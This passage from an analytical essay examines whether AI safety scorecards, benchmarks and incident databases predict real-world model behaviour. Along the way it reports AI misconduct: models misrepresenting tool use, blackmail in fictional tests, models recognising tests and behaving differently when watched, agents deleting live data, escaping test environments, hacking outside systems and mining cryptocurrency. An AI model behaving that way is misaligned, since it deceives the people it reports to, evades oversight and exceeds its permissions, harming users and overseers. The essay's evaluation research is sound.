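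A refusal rate also leaves out how many harmful requests a model receives. Suppose two models each refuse 99% of harmful requests, but one receives 1,000 a day and the other a million. The first gives 10 harmful answers a day and the second 10,000. Someone choosing between the models can reasonably compare refusal rates, but an insurer covering the two developers needs to know the number of requests as well.

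### How well the scores agree

The Institute's index uses four sets of tests, so their results can be compared on models from the same eight companies. Two of the sets are AIR-Bench and HELM Safety, a Stanford collection of five tests covering areas such as violence, fraud and discrimination. The third, TrustLLM, covers truthfulness, fairness, privacy and other qualities, and the fourth consists of the six tests in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index. Higher scores are better on every set except the Risk Index tests, where lower scores are better.

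| Developer | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

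Alibaba comes first on HELM Safety, where Z.ai is only sixth. Z.ai comes first on AIR-Bench, and Anthropic comes first on the other two sets of tests. The rank correlation between two sets of tests averages about 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of this agreement is due to Mistral, which is last on all four. Without Mistral, the average falls to about 0.49, so a buyer choosing among the other seven developers would often get a different answer from a different set of tests.

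Some disagreement is reasonable because the tests cover different things. The Center for AI Safety's six tests measure, among other things, whether a model lies under pressure and how well its confidence matches its accuracy, neither of which has much to do with refusing harmful requests. The Institute values these tests because their results correlate little with a model's general ability. This is useful because a score that mostly tracked ability would be a poor measure of safety.

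Some of the differences, however, come from how the averages handle missing or strange results. Google's model scored 0.00 on BBQ, the HELM Safety test of social bias. BBQ counts only exact matches with the expected answer, so the zero probably means the model answered in the wrong format. Google's average of 0.87 leaves this result out, while the averages for the other seven models include their BBQ scores. Including the zero would lower Google's average to 0.70 and move it from a tie for fourth place to seventh.

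Google's AIR-Bench figures also contain an error. Its average is listed as 0.77, but the four area scores being averaged range from 0.81 to 0.85, and an average can't be lower than every score in it.

Alibaba's average in the Center for AI Safety's tests covers only five of the six tests, because it has no result for resistance to attacks on AI agents, one of the hardest tests for most other models. If it had matched the other developers' average on that test, its overall figure would have been about 58.9 instead of 56.3, and it would have ranked below Google.

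The overall company grades only partly agree with these tests. Google DeepMind ranks third in the Institute's index but sixth of eight on the Center for AI Safety's tests, while xAI ranks near the bottom of the index but third on the tests. The rankings can differ because the index also covers governance and disclosure, but these results give a buyer little reason to take Google's higher company grade as a sign of a safer model.

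Any agreement between the index and the tests is weak confirmation because the reviewers saw the test results before grading. SaferAI's ratings aren't independent of the index either, since the Institute used SaferAI's evidence.

FAR.AI's leaderboard is a more independent comparison, because its results came out after the Institute had finished grading. It ranks Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google, and Google ahead of xAI, as the index does. But a random order would match the index about one time in 12. FAR.AI also tested newer models from three of the four companies, and its results differ from the Center for AI Safety's on whether Google's model or xAI's is safer.

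## Whether test scores match how AI models behave in use

A leaderboard measures how a model responds to test prompts, but a buyer needs to know how it will respond to ordinary requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 sets of safety tests, warns that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of such tests and found that they had no clear way to deal with the differences between tests and real use.

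Measuring those differences requires records of real use, which mostly belong to the companies that run the models. The most informative study so far comes from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's safety test and ChatGPT's behaviour

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four OpenAI models misbehaved in ChatGPT. The study sampled about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI grader checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

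For nine of these kinds, all involving disallowed content, the researchers also list each model's results on Challenging Prompts, one of OpenAI's usual safety tests. The test consists of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. Averaging each model's results across the nine kinds gives a small leaderboard, which can be compared with each model's total rate in actual use.

| Model | Average failure rate on the test | Failures in use, per 100,000 responses |
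|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 195 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 233 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5% | 225 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.4% | 274 |

The rank correlation between failure rates on the test and in use is zero. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5 on the test but misbehaved about 40% more often in use. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate halved on the test but fell by only 3% in use.

Four models are far too few to show whether test scores match behavior in use, and the totals count a response twice if it falls into two categories. The totals also depend heavily on sexual content, the most common category in use. Without it, the two rankings agree better, though GPT-5 still has the lowest rate in use and only the third-best test result. Users may also have asked for different things after each release. That would explain part of the mismatch without any flaw in the test, but the scores would still give buyers a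 poor forecast of behavior in use.

The individual categories show why a test score is hard to convert into a real failure rate. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the test prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In use, however, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving graphic violence. The test failure rate was about 1,200 times the rate in use for graphic violence and about 60 times for sexual content. None of the four models failed any test prompts about extremism, but their failure rates in use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

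Across three releases, the real rate for a category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The test score moved in the same direction in seven of them. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where the score never changed, and in the other three the score moved in the opposite direction.

A test made of difficult requests can still show whether a model withstands pressure. OpenAI continues to cite results on challenging requests as evidence that its newer GPT-6 Astra is safer than the model before it. The ChatGPT data suggest that such results poorly predict how often users will see failures.

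### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues also tried a test meant to resemble ordinary use, called deployment simulation. They took random conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. They used the share of bad responses to forecast how often the new model would respond badly in use. After its release, they graded real conversations the same way and compared the results.

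OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its simulation predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 comparisons, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as the previous model gives a correlation of 0.87, calculated from the published rates, compared with 0.88 for the simulation. Both methods have a median error of about 1.5. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but it had no statistically significant advantage overall (p = 0.66).

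The simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This helps somewhat, because forecasts matter most when rates change. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, so a developer can't use the simulation only where it works best. The simple comparison shows how much of the accuracy came from information already available, as it did with Bitsight's ratings, which added little to a forecast based on size and sector.

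The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the software that ran the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

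The study has good safeguards for a company testing its own method. The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 and revised them after its release, but before looking at the outcomes. They report an error that they corrected after seeing the outcomes, and say that the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047) should not count as confirmed. The data exclude business customers and users who don't share their conversations for training. The outcome is a response that a grader flagged, which may not have harmed anyone.

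Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during a single model's time in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI may have caused some of this variation by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A grade could therefore go out of date even though the model's name stays the same.

### Better results on one test without better behaviour elsewhere

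Training can change a test result without changing much else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that put Anthropic's Claude in fictional scenarios where it had a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate to 15%. When the training examples also gave ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and almost three times as much of this training text lowered it to about 1%.

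Training on scenarios similar to those in this test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered other situations, even though the problem seemed almost solved on the test itself. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

Another set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, produced the same improvement on the original test with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. A leaderboard based on the original test would have ranked the two trained models about equally, although this one behaved better across a wider range of situations.

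This also happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those it was trained on, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These results show that a large improvement on one narrow test can be a poor predictor of results even on other tests. They don't show how the models behaved with real users, because the audit is also a test. Anthropic was trying to fix the behaviour, but a developer who only wanted a better score could train a model in the same way.

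### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures it by counting how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested, and by asking the model to tell test transcripts from real ones.

Models are very good at recognizing tests when asked. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, and it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and, OpenAI reports, to 5.1% of simulated ones. It seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 mentioned tests much less often when it wasn't asked about them. Its written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses during alignment tests, and in 0.018% of responses in real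 conversations.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Researchers can estimate the effect of recognition by weakening the model's internal signals of being tested and running the test again. In one experiment, summarised by Longterm Wiki, mentions of being tested fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Even this small rise in percentage points could easily reorder a leaderboard on which several models score close to zero.

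Other results are mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which the effect of test awareness on behavior differed between models in size and direction, and another that found at most small effects in models with publicly available weights. Scorecards have no standard way to correct for this effect.

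Test awareness also makes it harder to compare older and newer models. According to Longterm Wiki, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected tests 58% of the time, and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1 22% of the time. If models behave better when they detect a test, newer models will look safer relative to older ones than they are.

Some evaluators have withheld results because models recognized they were being tested. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail tests because the model so often mentioned being tested, according to the company's report, quoted in Willison (2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model for the same reason. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found its tests of GPT-6 Astra much less informative because the model was aware of being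 tested. A leaderboard that publishes scores from such tests anyway may hide this uncertainty from buyers.

A test can still be useful when the model recognizes it as a test. The UK case study points out that some tasks look like tests wherever they appear. If users give a model the same tasks, it will classify them as tests in real use too, so the test will still represent that use fairly well. Real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests often involved school assignments or users trying out what the model could do.

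### What 1,000 prompts without a failure can show

Suppose a model answers 1,000 test prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

> (1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%

A model that passes all 1,000 prompts in a test could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence), or 3,000 failures per million uses. For other test sizes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, provided the model passes them all. A model that passed 200 prompts, about as many as RiskRubric originally used to provoke misbehaviour, could still fail on up to 1.5% of similar ones. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million prompts without a failure.

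This limit applies only if the test prompts are a random sample of the uses in question. The real rate will probably be lower if the prompts are harder than ordinary requests, and it could be higher if they leave out a kind of use that causes problems.

A test that finds no failures also can't distinguish between very small failure rates. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that ordinary sampling would almost always find zero failures whether the true probability was one in 10 billion or 10 billion times smaller.

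Large tests can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a dangerous one on another try. The researchers estimated this probability for each prompt, which is more informative than recording a single pass or fail. They then used the riskiest prompts in a small sample to forecast the riskiest prompt in a much larger one. If Q is the highest failure probability likely to appear among n prompts, their method assumes that

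> −ln Q = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are numbers fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the small sample. In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. The formula then predicts about 0.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic models from 2024, using AI-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, which is more dangerous than being too high. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by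 far more than a factor of ten. The largest misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average difference between the forecast and the true value was always below two percentage points.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. A more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested whether complete sampled answers contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

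These are good results for such small samples, but the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues therefore tested the effect of scale, not whether artificial prompts resemble real ones. Attackers also change their methods when old ones fail. It is also still difficult to find realistic examples of rare failures, and none of the methods tested in *PosteriorBench* (2026) did so both efficiently and faithfully.

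### Tests made from real failures

Researchers can also start with known failures and check whether a safeguard would have caught them. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources. They found 68 failures by chatbots and similar products for which enough of the conversation was public. They wrote a corrected version of each conversation, then ran ten safety filters, which flag harmful content, on both sets. They also asked three general-purpose models to act as filters for comparison. The table shows five of the filters and one of the models.

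| System | Failures flagged, out of 68 | False alarms, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 (0%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| LangchainEval | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| LLMGuard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| GPT-4o, used as a filter | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The false alarm rates here differ from those in the paper, which appears to divide false alarms by all flagged conversations instead of the 68 safe ones. The other five filters caught 35% to 56% of the failures.

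The two filters that raised no false alarms missed about nine in ten failures, partly because more than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information, which a filter can't recognise without knowing the facts. A safety score based on whether a model refuses hateful or violent requests wouldn't measure this kind of failure either.

The scoring was lenient toward filters that read one message at a time. They got credit for flagging anything in a failed conversation, even if they had reacted to the user's message and missed the AI's mistake. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because it wrote the first drafts of the corrected conversations. The filters date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

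If one in 1,000 ordinary conversations were a failure, only about 1% of GPT-4o's warnings would be correct. Le Jeune and colleagues advise against using their small collection as a quantitative benchmark. Public incidents are also an incomplete sample of failures.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported failures by AI agents as 108 tests, each with a matched control that left out the supposed cause. In one of the incidents, from July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In the rebuilt version, an agent fixing a bug runs software tests that use the live database, and in the control those tests use a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions where the software tests used the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

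Across all the incidents, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. This is strong evidence that the hazards cause the failures, and that newer models still have the same weaknesses. It doesn't show how often agents meet these hazards in ordinary work, or whether a model that does better on the rebuilt incidents will have fewer new incidents.

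The study also raises doubts about what security leaderboards measure. Of the 72 incidents that caused real harm, 62 involved no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its assigned task. All five models did more harm in replications without an attacker than in those where an attacker had hidden instructions in something the agent read. A model that resists attackers well could therefore still be likely to delete a customer's data by accident.

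### What developers know that outside scorers don't

Outside scorers usually lack recent conversations with real users. Williams and colleagues tested how much this matters by running their simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat simulation was right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

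Outsiders could therefore already make rough forecasts, at least for ordinary chat. But all the models in this test came from OpenAI, and WildChat's conversations came from users of OpenAI's older models, so this approach may work less well for other developers' models. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which can show whether the model was deceiving the user. Without that reasoning, the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

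The gap is probably wider for agents, because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other software. OpenAI used about 120,000 internal tasks to simulate its staff's coding agents. A second model imitated the responses of outside tools, with access to the original code and records of past responses. An AI judge comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the code and records, the judge made that mistake only 11.6% of the time. An outside scorer would need similar data to build such a test.

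Outsiders also rarely know a product's settings, such as its system prompt, filters and permissions, and small changes to these can greatly affect how a model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more in one fictional test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, and businesses often give models their own names. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 2% of runs when each tool's output came with a warning that named the hazard. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the five models tested caused harm in 83% to 98% of runs. A single grade for a model can't cover both situations. Developers don't know every customer's settings either, but they do know those of their own products.

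Developers can also monitor their models in use before releasing them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* draws on reports from staff who tried the model and on automated monitoring of early coding use. Anthropic later caught rare misbehaviour in its Mythos 5.1 model by monitoring internal use. Anthropic has this access, but it wrote after a series of cybersecurity incidents that reliably finding the most worrying behaviour before release "remains challenging".

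## Company grades set against AI incident records

Security ratings are tested against insurance claims and breach reports. The closest equivalent for AI companies is a set of public incident databases, which people and software compile mostly from news stories. These databases help show what kinds of harm AI causes, but they are a poor guide to how often a particular company's systems fail.

### What the incident databases count

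The best-known record is the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, its entry rule covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. A lawsuit can therefore count before a court has ruled on it. Near misses also count, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

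The database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The annual total was below 100 in every year before 2022. Stanford HAI notes that human editors check each submission, which makes the records more reliable but slower to appear. The editors also depend on what journalists and others have published, so the database favours English-language news and prominent cases. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years change as the database adds older incidents.

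The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. The monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over six months. The two records use very different methods, so a company could look much worse in one than in the other.

Combining the databases doesn't solve the problem, because they overlap. May, Krüger and Leich (2024), in *SoK: How Artificial-Intelligence Incidents Can Jeopardize Safety and Security*, merged four of them and started with about 2,400 entries. Three of the databases largely repeated incidents from the fourth, the AIAAIC repository, so adding up the totals would count many incidents two or three times.

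It is also unclear where one incident ends and the next begins. In the Netherlands, an algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse thousands of families of benefit fraud. Paeth and colleagues point out that editors could count this as one incident or as a separate one for each family. One entry covers a government investigation of more than a dozen fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance. A chatbot used by millions may mislead thousands of people in much the same way, and no editor could list every case. Insurance claims are easier to count because each client reports its own loss.

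### Naming the responsible company

To compare incidents with company grades, a researcher also has to attribute each incident to a company. Several companies may have contributed to the same system, and public reports often leave out which model it used.

For example, the Future of Life Institute lists a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide under Google DeepMind, although the chatbot came from a separate company, Character.AI. The family argued that Google was a co-creator because it had contributed money, staff and technology. Google replied that Character.AI had designed and managed its own models. Another compiler could reasonably have left the case out.

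*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, separates providers, which supply an AI system, from deployers, which put it to use. It merges duplicate entries from three databases and links each incident to every organisation in either role. This seems fairer than assigning each incident to one organisation, but a company whose model is built into many other firms' products will be linked to incidents involving any of those products.

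Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, consider matching by company or product name the least reliable way to connect past incidents with a system in use today. Most incidents involving a popular model come from uses unrelated to a given buyer's. An incident at another company may be more relevant if its system did the same job. They also warn that finding no matching incident doesn't mean there is no risk. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and Atherton is its lead editor, so both know its weaknesses well.

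Requiring a company name excludes many incidents. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) began with 1,130 incidents dated up to the end of 2024, and 320 remained after duplicates were removed and the rest were sorted by topic and linked to 47 AI companies. A test of company grades would exclude still more, because the Institute grades only nine companies.

### Machine classification of incidents

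A simple count gives a near miss the same weight as a death, so a good comparison would also need to measure severity. The MIT AI Incident Tracker is meant to do this. It uses a language model to read existing reports from the AI Incident Database and label each incident by cause, type of risk and severity.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check of these labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. The researchers compared eight language models' classifications with those labels.

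The two reviewers often disagreed about severity. When they rated each incident for ten types of harm, their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was higher, at 0.56, when they classified each system's risk under the EU AI Act's categories. On that task, four of the eight models agreed with the final labels less than chance would predict.

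After the researchers rewrote the instructions for the EU categories, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five sets of labels. But they had developed the instructions on the same ten incidents, so this result is probably inflated, much like SecurityScorecard's ratio, which came from weights tuned on known breaches. MIT acknowledges the problem and plans to set some incidents aside for a later check.

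Even a perfect result on severity would have been a modest achievement, because a model can match the reviewers' level of agreement without being very consistent. People agree more easily on what happened than on how bad it was. *Whose Risks Count?* reports agreement of 0.92 with a human coder on 100 incidents, but its labels covered the kind of risk and the organisations involved, not the severity of the harm.

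### The closest existing tests

No published study appears to have tested an AI safety scorecard against later incidents. Researchers have compared incident records with experts' rankings of risks and with developers' own warnings. These comparisons at least show whether experts and developers expect the kinds of failure that get reported.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most important security risks for applications built on language models, ranked by expert vote. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared this ranking with publicly reported incidents and found weak agreement, about 0.20 on the same kind of scale. The margin of error included zero, so the true agreement could be no better than chance.

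This may mean that the experts are wrong about which risks matter, that the most important attacks rarely become public, or that experts give weight to attacks that haven't happened yet. Comparing company grades with incidents is ambiguous in the same way, because either the grades or the incident records could be flawed.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks that developers report in model cards, the pages that describe AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 461,181 cards collected as of July 2024, only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. Most of them still contained the site's default text, which asks the developer to fill in the risks. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had any real information about risks.

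The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the risks from these cards and sort them into seven categories. They did the same with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Share of developers' warnings | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
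| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

The gap is largest for malicious use, such as scams with faked videos. Malicious use makes up more than a fifth of recorded incidents but only 4% of developers' warnings. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot and suggest that developers find it hard to anticipate what other people will do with a model.

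The gap may be smaller than it looks. The comparison counts every copy of a warning, so one widely copied card can count thousands of times. Most cards describe models that few people use, while the incidents that reach the news tend to involve well-known products. Journalists may also find a faked video of a politician more interesting than a model that works poorly in some dialects.

The copied sections are more relevant to scorecards, because a volume-based score that gave credit for having a risk section would have rewarded about 64,000 models, even though 85% of those sections contained nothing useful.

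### The December 2025 grades and what followed

The Future of Life Institute's index can provide at least a rough test. The Institute published grades in December 2025 and July 2026, and the July edition lists major incidents for each company. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) gives the December ranking. The table adds the listed incidents that clearly began after the December edition and before the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

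| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | New incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (1st) | C+ (1st) | Alleged use of Claude in a strike that hit a school in Iran |
| OpenAI | C+ (2nd) | C (2nd) | Mass shooting in Canada by a ChatGPT user |
| Google DeepMind | C (3rd) | C (3rd) | None |
| xAI | D (4th) | F (7th) | Mass production of sexualised images |
| Z.ai | D (5th) | D- (5th) | None |
| Meta | D (6th) | D+ (4th) | None |
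| DeepSeek | D (7th) | F (8th) | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (8th) | D- (6th) | None |

The companies with new incidents ranked first, second and fourth in December, whereas a ranking that predicted the incidents would have put most of these companies near the bottom. There are 15 ways to pair a company that had a new incident with one that didn't. The company with the incident ranked worse in only one pair, xAI and Google DeepMind, so the AUC is about 7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A random ranking would do this badly about one time in 28.

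This is far too little data to conclude that good grades lead to incidents. The three events also aren't equally well established. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that the military used Claude in the strike, and the official investigation was still open when the Institute collected its evidence.

The result also depends on how each incident is dated. OpenAI banned the Canadian attacker's account eight months before the shooting, after staff had reportedly recommended alerting the police. The decision not to alert them came before the December grades, but the deaths came after. Another man died in October 2025, and his family, which blames Google's Gemini, sued in 2026. If incidents count from when they became public, Google, Meta and Alibaba would arguably join the list, and the AUC would rise to 25%.

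Some dates in the Institute's list are wrong. The list places a cyberattack on DeepSeek in January 2026 but cites a Reuters article from January 2025. This error makes the attack appear to have happened after DeepSeek's December grade.

OpenAI's apparent drop from C+ to C also means little. Its July score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the value of a C+, and the Institute calls it a C+ elsewhere in the same publication.

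### Whether xAI's grade led or followed its incidents

In December 2025, xAI ranked fourth of eight companies. Within weeks, users of its Grok model were producing sexualised images of real people. One estimate put the total at about three million in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children. On 4 January, the company responded by warning users who made illegal content. On 15 January, it announced technical limits on the social network X, but journalists found that the separate Grok app still allowed such images.

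Three teenagers sued in March. In July, the Institute gave xAI an F for current harms, and xAI fell to seventh place overall. Reviewers cited the images. Its grade fell after the incident, so a buyer who relied on the December ranking would have preferred xAI to Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba just before one of the largest incidents on the list. Its earlier D was already poor, so the index had given some warning that xAI was risky, but not that it was riskier than the companies ranked below it.

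The images probably explain only part of xAI's fall. Current harms is one of six domains, so xAI would have needed about 1.4 more points there to pass Z.ai and take fifth place, which means a grade somewhere between D+ and C instead of an F. To stay ahead of Meta, it would have needed four more points, which means at least an A.

According to Kulp, Meta was the only American company that didn't answer the December survey. In July, Meta answered and xAI didn't, and the two moved in opposite directions in the ranking. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, so the survey responses can't fully explain the changes in rank. Even so, these changes are weak evidence of whether either company's products became safer.

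### The agent incidents of 2026

After the July edition, the two top-ranked companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed more serious problems. Both reported that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in a December 2026 article about a planned European investigation.

According to *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026), OpenAI reviewed its models' behaviour and found that agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. The timeline also covers a report by Transluce, an outside research group, that agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce found similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but didn't confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

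Those attempts took place on 28 May and 9 June, and Transluce reported them to the Canadian government on 28 September. The first attempt happened before the Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July grades, but reviewers couldn't have known about it. An incident can be missing from a scorecard for months after it happens, and a researcher who dated this one by its publication would wrongly place it after the evidence cutoff.

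The index had identified a related weakness in its July edition, when the Institute reported that companies rarely examined the risks of using their own models internally. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic both got a D+ in the domain that includes monitoring and control of internal models, but no company got a higher grade there, so the index still ranked the two first. The low marks were justified, but the ranking would not have helped predict which companies would report the next incidents.

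Such incidents also occur at companies with poor grades. Researchers at Alibaba, which ranked last in December, reported in a 2025 paper that an experimental agent called ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training. The agent also diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either, and Alibaba's firewall caught the activity.

### Poor forecasts, exposure or disclosure

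The grades may not predict incidents, since the index mostly grades practices and disclosures. That alone wouldn't explain why recorded incidents are concentrated near the top of the ranking, because incidents unrelated to the grades would fall near the top and the bottom about equally often. If the concentration is more than chance, something else must be increasing the number of recorded incidents at companies with good grades.

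Exposure is an obvious possible explanation. The leading companies have some of the most widely used products, and a popular model can be involved in incidents across many unrelated uses, as Kornilova and colleagues note. OpenAI accounts for five of the roughly 16 events on the Institute's July list (the total depends on how the lawsuits are grouped), which fits the very wide use of ChatGPT.

Exposure depends on how capable a company's agents are and how often it tests them, as well as on how many users it has. An agent can escape a test environment only if it is capable enough to find a way out, and more tests give such agents more opportunities. A company with weak agents could therefore have a clean record even with poor safeguards.

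But exposure doesn't fully explain which companies had incidents. Google and Meta also reach enormous numbers of people, and neither had a listed incident that clearly began between the two editions. xAI had the largest incident by number of images, although its products are probably less widely used than Google's or Meta's. That incident seems to have had more to do with what xAI allowed Grok to do than with how many people used it.

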